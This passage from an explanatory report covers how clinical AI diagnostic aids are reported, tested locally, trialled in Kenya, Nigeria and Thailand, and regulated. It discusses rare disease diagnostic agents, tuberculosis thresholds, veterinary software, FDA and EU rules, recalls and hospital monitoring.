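| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting how researchers built or tested a prediction model | Among other things, where the data came from, how the researchers chose the sample size, how well the model performed and whether it was fair |
| STARD-AI | Reporting a test of diagnostic accuracy | The items of the older STARD list plus 18 new or modified ones, on matters such as datasets, the AI test itself and bias |
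| DECIDE-AI | Reporting a small live study | 17 items specific to AI, such as errors, harms and how often users disagreed with the aid, and 10 general ones |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging a study's quality, risk of bias and relevance | Answers to 16 questions about how researchers built the model and 18 about how they tested it, covering participants, predictors, outcome and analysis |

Compliance with reporting guidelines is poor, though it varies by field. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that 22 machine-learning studies met 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, the average for 28 studies was 60%. In such averages, a paper's title and its calibration results count equally, and researchers tend to omit the more important items. *Artificial Intelligence in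 Arthroplasty*, on joint replacement, cites a check of abstracts in which fewer than one in five gave confidence intervals, so most did not show how uncertain their results were.

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 studies against the DECIDE-AI reporting checklist. The studies met 85% of the general items but only 30% of the AI-specific ones. The comparison is partly unfair, because nine of the studies appeared before the checklist was published in May 2022. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found gaps in randomised trials too. Only 36.5% of the trial reports analysed the AI's errors, and none described how the researchers handled poor-quality input data. The Toronto file-format problem shows why reports should include that description.

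A well-reported study can still be unsound. Lawrence and colleagues rated all 61 validations at high risk of bias using the 2019 version of PROBAST, most often because of how the researchers had measured performance or handled missing data. A high risk of bias in one domain is enough for that rating, but 74% of the validations would have received it even with a faultless analysis, usually because of how the researchers had chosen participants.

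### Testing at the hospital that will use the aid

A hospital cannot tell from any of these studies how an aid will perform on its own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, or about 40% and 29% of all hospitals. Hospitals with more money, those in larger health systems and those that built their own models were more likely to have tested them.

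The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a "test" could mean anything from a year-long silent run to a check of 20 cases. Better information is hard to find. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services oversee models in use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire these models.

Some radiology departments test an aid before launch. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team ran its software with the output hidden from staff, then used the results to choose the software's settings. The Toronto model failed at its connection to existing IT systems. Yet Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that the bar for starting AI-supported screening is rather low, because it mainly involves connecting software to such systems.

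Adelaide University reports that Melissa McCradden, who worked on the review of silent runs, would like such runs to be mandatory. A small clinic could not meet the usual standard of precision in a short run. If it assesses 100 patients a month and 5% are ill, it would take 28 months to see the 139 ill patients required. But even a short one can catch a gross fault. If a model has a specificity of 69%, the chance that it flags ten unrelated healthy patients in a row is less than one in 100,000, so a fault like the one in Toronto would be obvious within days.

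## Rare diseases, low-resource clinics and veterinary practice

A small clinic may take years to collect the 139 ill patients needed to measure an aid's sensitivity precisely. For a disease that affects one person in 50,000, a health service would have to find every patient in a population of seven million to reach that number. Veterinary practices and clinics without doctors see plenty of patients, but often nobody on site can tell whether the aid was right.

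### Rare diseases

Researchers usually call a disease rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. More than 7,000 such diseases are known, and patients often wait over five years for a diagnosis, so even an imperfect aid could help.

Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, tested MendelScan, software that searches British family doctors' records for signs of 34 rare diseases. Its developers, who wrote most of the paper, built the rules from published criteria and expert advice. Rules built this way don't need many training cases, but testing them still does. Only one of the 24 million patients in the database had a recorded diagnosis of Good syndrome, an immune disorder. For fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, in which muscle turns to bone, 229 patients had the diagnostic code, and the software flagged none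 of them. But the code also covers other diseases, and probably fewer than 20 of the 229 had this one, so the result reveals little about how the software would do with real cases.

The median sensitivity was 3.8% and the median specificity 99.9966%. In a population of a million with 20 ill people, software with those figures would flag about 35 people, of whom on average fewer than one would have the disease. Flagging them may still be worthwhile, since the NHS accepts a positive predictive value of 3% for urgent cancer referrals. But the absence of a flag is very weak evidence against disease, because it lowers the odds by only about 4%.

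Systems built on language models can look up diseases that were scarce in their training data. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, DeepRare, which searches medical literature and past cases, proposes diagnoses, looks for evidence against them and ranks those that remain. The researchers tested it on 6,563 cases of 3,134 diseases, or about two per disease. When DeepRare was given only symptoms, its accuracy depended heavily on where the cases came from.

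| Source of cases | Cases | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers (RareBench-MME) | 40 | 78% |
| Case reports (MyGene2) | 146 | 74% |
| Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai | 975 | 58% |
| A Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV-Rare) | 1,875 | 29% |

Published cases tend to be typical and well documented, so the hospital figures are the better guide to practice. Among 168 Shanghai patients whose genes had been sequenced, adding the genetic data raised the share of correct first answers from 39.9% to 69.1%.

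DeepRare also did better than five experienced physicians on 163 Shanghai cases, ranking the right diagnosis first in 64.4%, against their 54.6%. It still ranked a wrong diagnosis first in 58 cases, and in 35 the right one was not among its top five. The comparison began with 200 cases, but physicians rejected 37 for lack of information, and a clinic cannot exclude patients for that reason. DeepRare and the physicians both worked from a list of standard symptom terms, so the physicians could not examine or question patients.

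Another limitation is that every test patient had a rare disease, whereas nearly everyone in ordinary practice has a common one. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization*, found that even advanced models had trouble distinguishing rare diseases from common ones. Their system, Hygieia, therefore first classifies a disease as probably common or probably rare. One of Hygieia's test sets had only five patients, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of 55%.

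The citations these systems supply can help doctors check an answer, but they can also be wrong. Physicians who reviewed 180 DeepRare cases agreed with 95.4% of its evidence. The failures included plausible web addresses that did not exist, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Confidence scores may catch some errors. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) examined 85 cases in which a system called liteOdyssey did worse than the language model it was built on. Its confidence was low or moderate in 70 of them and high in the other 15.

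Few of these tools have been rigorously tested. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, reviewed 81 studies of diagnostic aids for rare childhood diseases. Only 21 of these studies included external validation, and only 12 had a prospective component.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and, in much of Kenya, no senior colleague to consult. In February 2024 Penda added a language model, AI Consult, to its record system, and clinicians clicked a button to get its comments on a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own staff audited 100 visits and found no unsafe response.

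An outside panel of physicians was much less satisfied. As mentioned earlier, it found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024 (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). At that rate, an audit of 100 visits would find no harmful recommendations only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, or the cases differed.

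The panel judged that the tool's advice followed local guidelines in 1,455 of the encounters. At least 101 of the harmful recommendations must therefore have come in those encounters, so checking an aid against guidelines is not enough. Invented content, mostly misread abbreviations and drug names, appeared in only 50 encounters, so it cannot explain most of the harmful advice.

Of the harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) reached the final record, although clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of all encounters. Clinicians do not seem to have filtered out the harmful advice well, though some of it may have matched what they had already written.

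Penda introduced a new version in January 2025. It runs whenever a clinician finishes a field in the record and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The developers set the thresholds by rewording the instructions to the model. Early versions gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so the developers relaxed that rule but kept the alert for missing vital signs.

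Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda, OpenAI and the county government, compared clinicians with and without this version over 39,849 visits. Physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had the tool, or about one fewer in every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

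The randomised trial followed, running from April to July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

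| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours it. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, whose patients were unevenly split between the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. If treatment failed more often at that clinic for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

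The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08. In absolute terms, the tool's effect might be anywhere from preventing 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients to causing one. The trial could have detected a halving of treatment failures but not a modest benefit. The lack of serious adverse events attributed to the tool is only weak reassurance, because detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says that many primary-care conditions clear up by themselves, so better advice can do little to change the outcome.

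An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified. In at least 439 of those, the clinician had failed to follow good advice fully, so automation bias was not the main problem with these alerts. Because the sample included only red alerts, it could not show how often the tool gave a green signal when it should have given a red one.

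In a separate review of 2,000 encounters, experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. A study in Nigeria gives reason to doubt such ratings. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two clinics in Kano wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient. Later, without knowing which plan was which, the physician compared both with what the patient had needed.

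The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and liked the advice. Academic physicians who saw only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also suggested little benefit. The revised plans dropped some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more disease. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

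A language model can make a plan consistent with the notes, but neither it nor a reviewer who reads only the notes can account for a symptom that nobody recorded. The higher ratings in Kenya may therefore partly reflect better notes. The Kenyan improvement may still be real, though, because the Nigerian health workers had less training than Kenyan clinical officers and used a different tool.

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so Penda and the researchers were mainly responsible for checking the tool.

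### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms, and Thailand has too few specialists to examine everyone at risk. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed 11 Thai clinics that used Google's software to read retinal photographs. Nurses took the pictures, often in rooms they could not darken properly. In the first six months the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade.

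Rejecting a bad image is a sensible form of abstention, but it works only if someone nearby can take over. Under the clinics' rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a day off work for somebody with healthy eyes. Slow internet connections also delayed the results. Tests on stored images would not have revealed either problem. A clinic could reduce trips to specialists with better lighting, or by having a specialist review rejected images remotely before referring the patient.

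### Thresholds for tuberculosis software

Tuberculosis programmes often have X-ray machines but no radiologist. Software can score each image, and people who score above a threshold then give sputum for a laboratory test. The World Health Organization conditionally recommends such software for people aged 15 and over, and six products met its standards in 2025, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*. The WHO has not set a universal threshold, and programmes are expected to choose a target sensitivity and find the score that achieves it locally.

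*Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* describes an extreme case in which researchers ran an X-ray algorithm on localizer images, the quick overview pictures a CT scanner takes before the main scan. At the threshold that had worked best in earlier tests, sensitivity was 16.6% and specificity 98.8%. A lower threshold, chosen on the new images, raised sensitivity to 61.2% but cut specificity to 71.7%. If 10 of 1,000 people screened had tuberculosis, the algorithm would find about two of them at the old threshold and send 14 people for a sputum test. At the new threshold it would find six and send 286. A programme that can afford only 50 tests could not use the new threshold, and neither threshold makes up for the algorithm's limited ability to distinguish people with tuberculosis from those without (AUC 0.72).

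Setting a threshold properly requires sputum tests from people with normal-looking X-rays as well as those with suspicious ones. According to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, many studies tested people without symptoms only if their X-ray looked suspicious. These studies miss patients who have no symptoms and a normal-looking X-ray, so they overestimate sensitivity. Small samples also make the threshold unreliable. A programme with 20 confirmed cases that wants 90% sensitivity would set the threshold just low enough to catch 18 of them, so the threshold would depend on the scores of two or three people.

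A single threshold may also work poorly for some patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* reports that people who have had tuberculosis before can get high scores without active disease, and that people with HIV and older people may have unusual X-rays that affect sensitivity. An HIV clinic should therefore be wary of using a threshold set for general screening.

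### Veterinary practice

Veterinary radiologists are scarce, so many practices send X-rays to commercial software. Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and state-of-the-art commercial AI*, compared one widely used product with radiologists on images of dogs and cats and concluded that it performed "almost as well as the best veterinary radiologist". In a commentary on the study, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) note that the software had high specificity but lower sensitivity than the radiologists, and that Ndiaye and colleagues saw confirming normal cases as the software's strength.

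High specificity does not support that conclusion, because confirming that an animal is healthy requires high sensitivity, where the product was weaker. Suppose 300 of 1,000 X-rays show an abnormality, and software has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 70%. It clears 665 normal images and 90 abnormal ones, so 12% of its all-clears are wrong.

Tests can also leave out the hardest images. *Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiography* describes a test of whether another commercial product, from Vetology, could detect fluid in the lungs caused by heart disease on 500 chest X-rays of dogs. The researchers excluded 19 images for technical reasons, but a veterinary practice still has to decide how to care for a dog when the image is poor.

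Veterinarians usually have little evidence with which to judge a diagnostic tool. In the United States, companies do not need the FDA's approval before they sell a veterinary device, although the agency can act against unsafe or misleadingly labelled ones. The EU's medical device rules cover only products for humans. A company can therefore sell a veterinary image-reading tool without showing a regulator how accurate it is. Many of the algorithms are also proprietary, as *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making* notes, so buyers cannot inspect how they reach their results.

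A wrong result harms the animal, and the owner usually pays for the needless tests or late treatment. The veterinarian remains professionally responsible for the diagnosis, but the law generally treats animals as property. Many US states limit compensation to the animal's market value, sometimes with treatment costs added. For an ordinary pet, this is often less than the cost of a lawsuit, so developers have little financial reason to prevent such errors.

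### Limiting harm without a specialist on site

False alarms are easiest to control where a good confirmatory test exists. A sputum test can correct a false tuberculosis alert within days, and a genetic test can often rule out a suggested rare disease before anyone treats it. Veterinarians can order another scan or consult a remote radiologist if the owner agrees to pay. Many decisions in a Kenyan clinic, such as whether a cough needs antibiotics, have no such test. For these, the best check may be to phone patients afterwards, as the trial's staff did on days 3 and 14. A clinic could keep phoning a random sample of patients at little cost.

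Missed cases are harder to find, especially when the disease is rare. A veterinary practice could send a radiologist 100 randomly chosen images that the software had cleared. If 12% of all-clears were wrong, the radiologist would find about 12 errors, enough to reveal a serious problem. A tuberculosis programme that tested 300 unflagged people and found no disease would know only that the rate among unflagged people was probably below 1%. If 1% of everyone screened is ill, the software could still be missing nearly every case. The programme would need about 3,000 negative tests to show that the software misses no more than about a tenth of cases, so several programmes would probably have to share the work.

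Doctors should never rule out a rare disease because the software has not flagged it. They can run the search again as the patient's record grows. Researchers identify some 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases each year, so a patient whom the software could not diagnose this year may have a recognisable disease the next.

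## Regulation, incident reports and recalls

A clinic that cannot test a diagnostic aid itself depends on the evidence regulators require from the manufacturer before sale, and on whether anyone reports later errors. Regulators require less evidence than many buyers probably assume, since most AI-enabled devices in the United States reached the market because they resembled an older product.

### Clearance by similarity

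In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the 691 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had listed by July 2023. Of these, 668 (96.7%) came through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. In essence, the new device must have the same purpose as the predicate and raise no new kind of safety question. Another 20 went through De Novo review, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Only three went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which the FDA typically requires when a device could cause serious injury or illness.

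A 510(k) application does not always need its own clinical study. This is reasonable when a company changes a detail of a well-tested product, but small losses can add up. Suppose each new device's sensitivity is 2 percentage points lower than its predicate's, and the FDA accepts each difference as minor. If the first device had a sensitivity of 90%, its fifth successor would have 80%. Lin and colleagues also cite a finding that a third of the AI-enabled devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway descend from devices without AI.

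### Software that needs no clearance

US law does not treat all medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out:

1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals from a test or monitor.
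2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or makes recommendations to them, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets them review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition rules out every aid that analyzes X-rays, mammograms or retinal photographs, but a language model that comments on typed notes can meet it.

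On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on how it interprets these conditions. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added restrictions not in the law. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the new version also drops automation bias and how quickly the clinician has to decide as considerations under the third condition.

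*(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, by Arnall Golden Gregory, explains that software that estimates future heart risk from established measures such as blood pressure and smoking can be exempt, but becomes a regulated device if it predicts an imminent event or uses unvalidated inputs. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made its changes without first asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

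The new policy has a practical benefit, since software that must list several options may have to add bad options to a good one. But Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and clinicians often want to find out whether only one option is appropriate. When the software's single recommendation is wrong, it is not the only reasonable option. The fourth condition also relies on clinicians to check the advice, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that they often won't.

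### Updates and generative AI

An AI-enabled device may change many times after the FDA has reviewed it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of authorised radiology devices had received software updates. A change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new submission. However, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without another review. For example, a company might plan to retrain its model on images from new scanners and release the retrained model only if its sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 90%.

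Such plans can get improvements to patients sooner. But a hospital may then be using a different model from the one it tested, so it needs to know which version is running.

Generative AI fits these arrangements poorly, because its answers vary and the underlying model often belongs to another company. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that proposes rating risk along two axes (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The first axis is what the software does, which ranges from only offering information, to directing an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A program that lists possible causes of a mild rash would rank low on both axes. One that tells a nurse to send home a patient with chest pain would rank higher on the first and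 very high on the second.

The first axis is a proxy for the probability of harm, on the reasoning that people catch fewer errors as software becomes more independent. This is plausible, but the axis rates only the software's intended use. If clinicians accept its suggestions without checking them, the software is in practice more independent than its rating implies.

The FDA loosely models testing before sale on how physicians train and qualify. The software would first take benchmark tests that use fixed sets of questions or cases. Its performance would then be confirmed clinically, perhaps on past patients' records, in a silent run, with actors playing patients or in a prospective study. After sale, manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of the output and watch for declining performance. In the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty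 before sale in exchange for such monitoring. Lenz doubts that it would, because the agency has proposed similar exchanges for other devices but been reluctant to make them. She also objects that the paper does not explain how a company should define acceptable performance for software whose answers vary.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists further gaps. The FDA's paper does not explain which generative products count as devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the levels relate to the agency's existing risk classes. It makes clear that the company selling the finished device must evaluate it, even if another company built the underlying model. Model developers could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device companies to use.

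The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. The agency's web page describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, as it was after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI in 2019.

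### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no close equivalent of the US exemption. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* notes that almost all medical device software is in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, or higher. Manufacturers of such software need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to check devices, and cannot simply declare that their software meets the rules.

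That assessment also brings the software under the EU's AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party assessment. Its manufacturer must then meet the Act's requirements, including those on training data, risk management, human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping, as well as those of device law.

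These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and migration control, they start on 2 December 2027. That list also includes emergency patient triage, so an aid that ranks emergency patients by urgency may have to comply by the earlier date.

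A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) stresses that a significant change to the design ends this exemption. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before August 2028 and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the product safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they qualify for the exemption, and this deadline may cover many aids in public hospitals.

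MedTech Europe (2026), a trade association of device makers, had argued that companies should meet the AI requirements through device law alone, rather than under two sets of rules. Lawmakers allowed the equivalent for machinery but not for medical devices. However, they instructed the European Commission to remove overlapping requirements by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection.

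The dispute has since moved to a reform of device law. Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission's proposal of December 2025 would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, so the Act's duties for these devices could shrink before they take effect. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December 2026. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that fewer independent checks and exceptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern has some basis, because for many aids the notified body is the only outsider that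 examines the evidence before sale.

In Great Britain, where the AI Act does not apply, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates diagnostic software under general device rules. Manufacturers can still sell many products there that carry the EU's CE mark. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had more detailed duties to collect and report safety data after sale. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

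### The evidence behind devices on the market

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for clinical performance studies of all 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found a reported study for 505 devices (56%). Another 218 (24%) had none, and for the remaining 180 (20%) the public documents did not show whether there was one.

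Even when a device's public summary reports a study, a buyer may learn little from it. Of the 691 summaries that Lin and colleagues read, only 166 (24%) gave the device's sensitivity and 43 (6%) its positive predictive value. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three had results on patient outcomes such as survival. Sixty summaries (9%) compared performance between groups of patients. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain, so these figures show what a hospital can find out and may understate what the regulator knew.

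The median sample size was 300 patients among the summaries that stated one. If 30 of 300 patients were ill and the device detected 27 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 97%.

Lin and colleagues found that 19% of the summaries from 2021 onwards reported an assessment of demographic bias, compared with 3% of earlier ones. But the share that reported a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

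### From an incident to a recall

Suppose software for brain scans misses a bleed and a doctor sends the patient home. Days later the patient returns, now worse, and a new scan shows the bleed. An incident report will follow only if someone looks at the first scan again, learns that the software had found no bleed, and suspects that this contributed to the missed diagnosis. The staff may instead conclude that the bleed was hard to see. If the patient goes to a different hospital, the staff there may not know that the first one used the software.

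If staff do make the connection, US rules require the hospital to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, normally within 30 days. Doctors' own practices don't have to report, but they can do so voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. In the EU, the manufacturer must tell the national authority about a serious incident, generally within 15 days, or ten if the patient has died. None of these duties cover software outside the legal definition of a device, so a harmful answer from an exempt language model may not appear in any of these records.

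The manufacturer then looks for the cause. If the product breaks the law because it is defective or dangerous, the company may have to recall it. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a recall can be a correction or a removal, so recalled software often stays in use after an update. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves. The FDA checks their reasoning and can order a recall if a company refuses, but rarely does. In Europe, manufacturers send customers a field safety notice describing the problem and the remedy, and national authorities publish it.

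Chen and colleagues counted 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices up to March 2024 and attributed 42% of them to software design, compared with 7% of recalls for all devices cleared through 510(k). The companies were still investigating another 23% of the AI recalls.

Few of these recalls seem to concern a model that gives too many wrong answers. Lin and colleagues describe an example from each of 40 recalled devices, including weak batteries, a scanner loud enough to damage hearing, images that appeared flipped, and software that could bring up another patient's scan. Only one example involves low sensitivity. This is partly because a recall requires a defect. If a manufacturer has shown that its aid detects 90% of cancers, the aid is working as promised when it misses the other 10%.

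### What 43 recalls can show

By August 2024 companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. Recalls were about three times as common among devices without a reported clinical study as among those with one.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year, typical device (95% interval) |
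|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

The last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for other differences between devices. "Typical" means a radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems. The gap between the rows is much smaller in this column, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Much of the threefold difference may therefore come from the kinds of device that lack studies. Hardware probably explains part of it, since companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only products.

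Ren and colleagues express each association as a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of recall in two groups of devices at any given time. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

| Feature of the device | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Reported problems with usage | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| No information about a clinical study | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

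Only the first interval lies entirely above 1. Ren and colleagues counted a feature as a risk if its ratio had at least an 80% probability of being above 1, which is a lenient standard. Missing information about studies met that standard, but Ren and colleagues do not list the confirmed lack of a study among the features associated with recall. The data are compatible with clinical studies preventing many recalls or hardly any.

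Usage problems, in which someone used the device in a way the manufacturer had not intended, were reported for 31 devices, and companies recalled 12 of those. A link between usage problems and recalls is plausible, because a confusing display can lead to errors even when the model is accurate. However, the analysis does not show that such reports give early warning of a recall, because it recorded only whether anyone had reported a problem by August 2024, and some reports may have come after the recall. European safety notices have a similar flaw as predictors, since a company usually issues one because it has already decided to correct the product.

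The model estimates a 49% chance of recall within a year for a typical device with a usage problem in a European notice and no clinical study. The interval runs from 10% to 98%, which would be too wide to help a hospital decide whether to keep the device.

### Why neither source gives a rate of harm

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 incident reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care and 4% near misses. The 16% is a share of the events that someone chose, or was obliged, to report, not of all patients or of the patients for whom a device made an error.

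The reports do not show the rate of harm, because they give neither the total number of patients harmed nor the number on whom clinicians used the devices. Suppose the reports describe 40 harmed patients. If clinicians used the devices on ten million patients and reported every harm, the rate was 4 per million patients. If they used the devices on one million patients and reported one harm in 100, the rate was 4,000 per million.

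Malfunctions are probably more likely to be reported than injuries from missed diagnoses, because a frozen screen is obvious immediately, while a missed cancer may come to light two years later, if at all. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events for 36 devices, including 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These figures are consistent with such a reporting bias, but malfunctions could also be far more common than injuries, and the reports cannot show which explanation is right. They also don't usually show whether the fault lay in the model, the scanner, the data connection or the way someone used the device.

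Recall counts are an even poorer measure of the rate of harm, because they count products. A recall may concern a fault that injured nobody or one that affected thousands of patients. A device without a recall may be safe, little used, or used by people who never checked its answers. A company that looks carefully for faults may also recall more products than one that doesn't.

### Monitoring in the hospital

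A hospital can track an aid's errors better than the national databases can, because its own records show how often it used the aid. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose checks for each of the five stages from error to harm, with a named person or group responsible for each.

| What the hospital measures | What triggers action | Who is accountable | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming data, such as missing values and the mix of patients | An unexplained change, or data outside the tested range | Developer or data manager; a responsible clinician | Delay the launch, investigate, test again |
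| The model's accuracy, abstentions and errors by patient group | Results below a limit set in advance, or worse after an update | Model's owner or developer; the hospital | Restrict use, restore the old version or suspend the aid |
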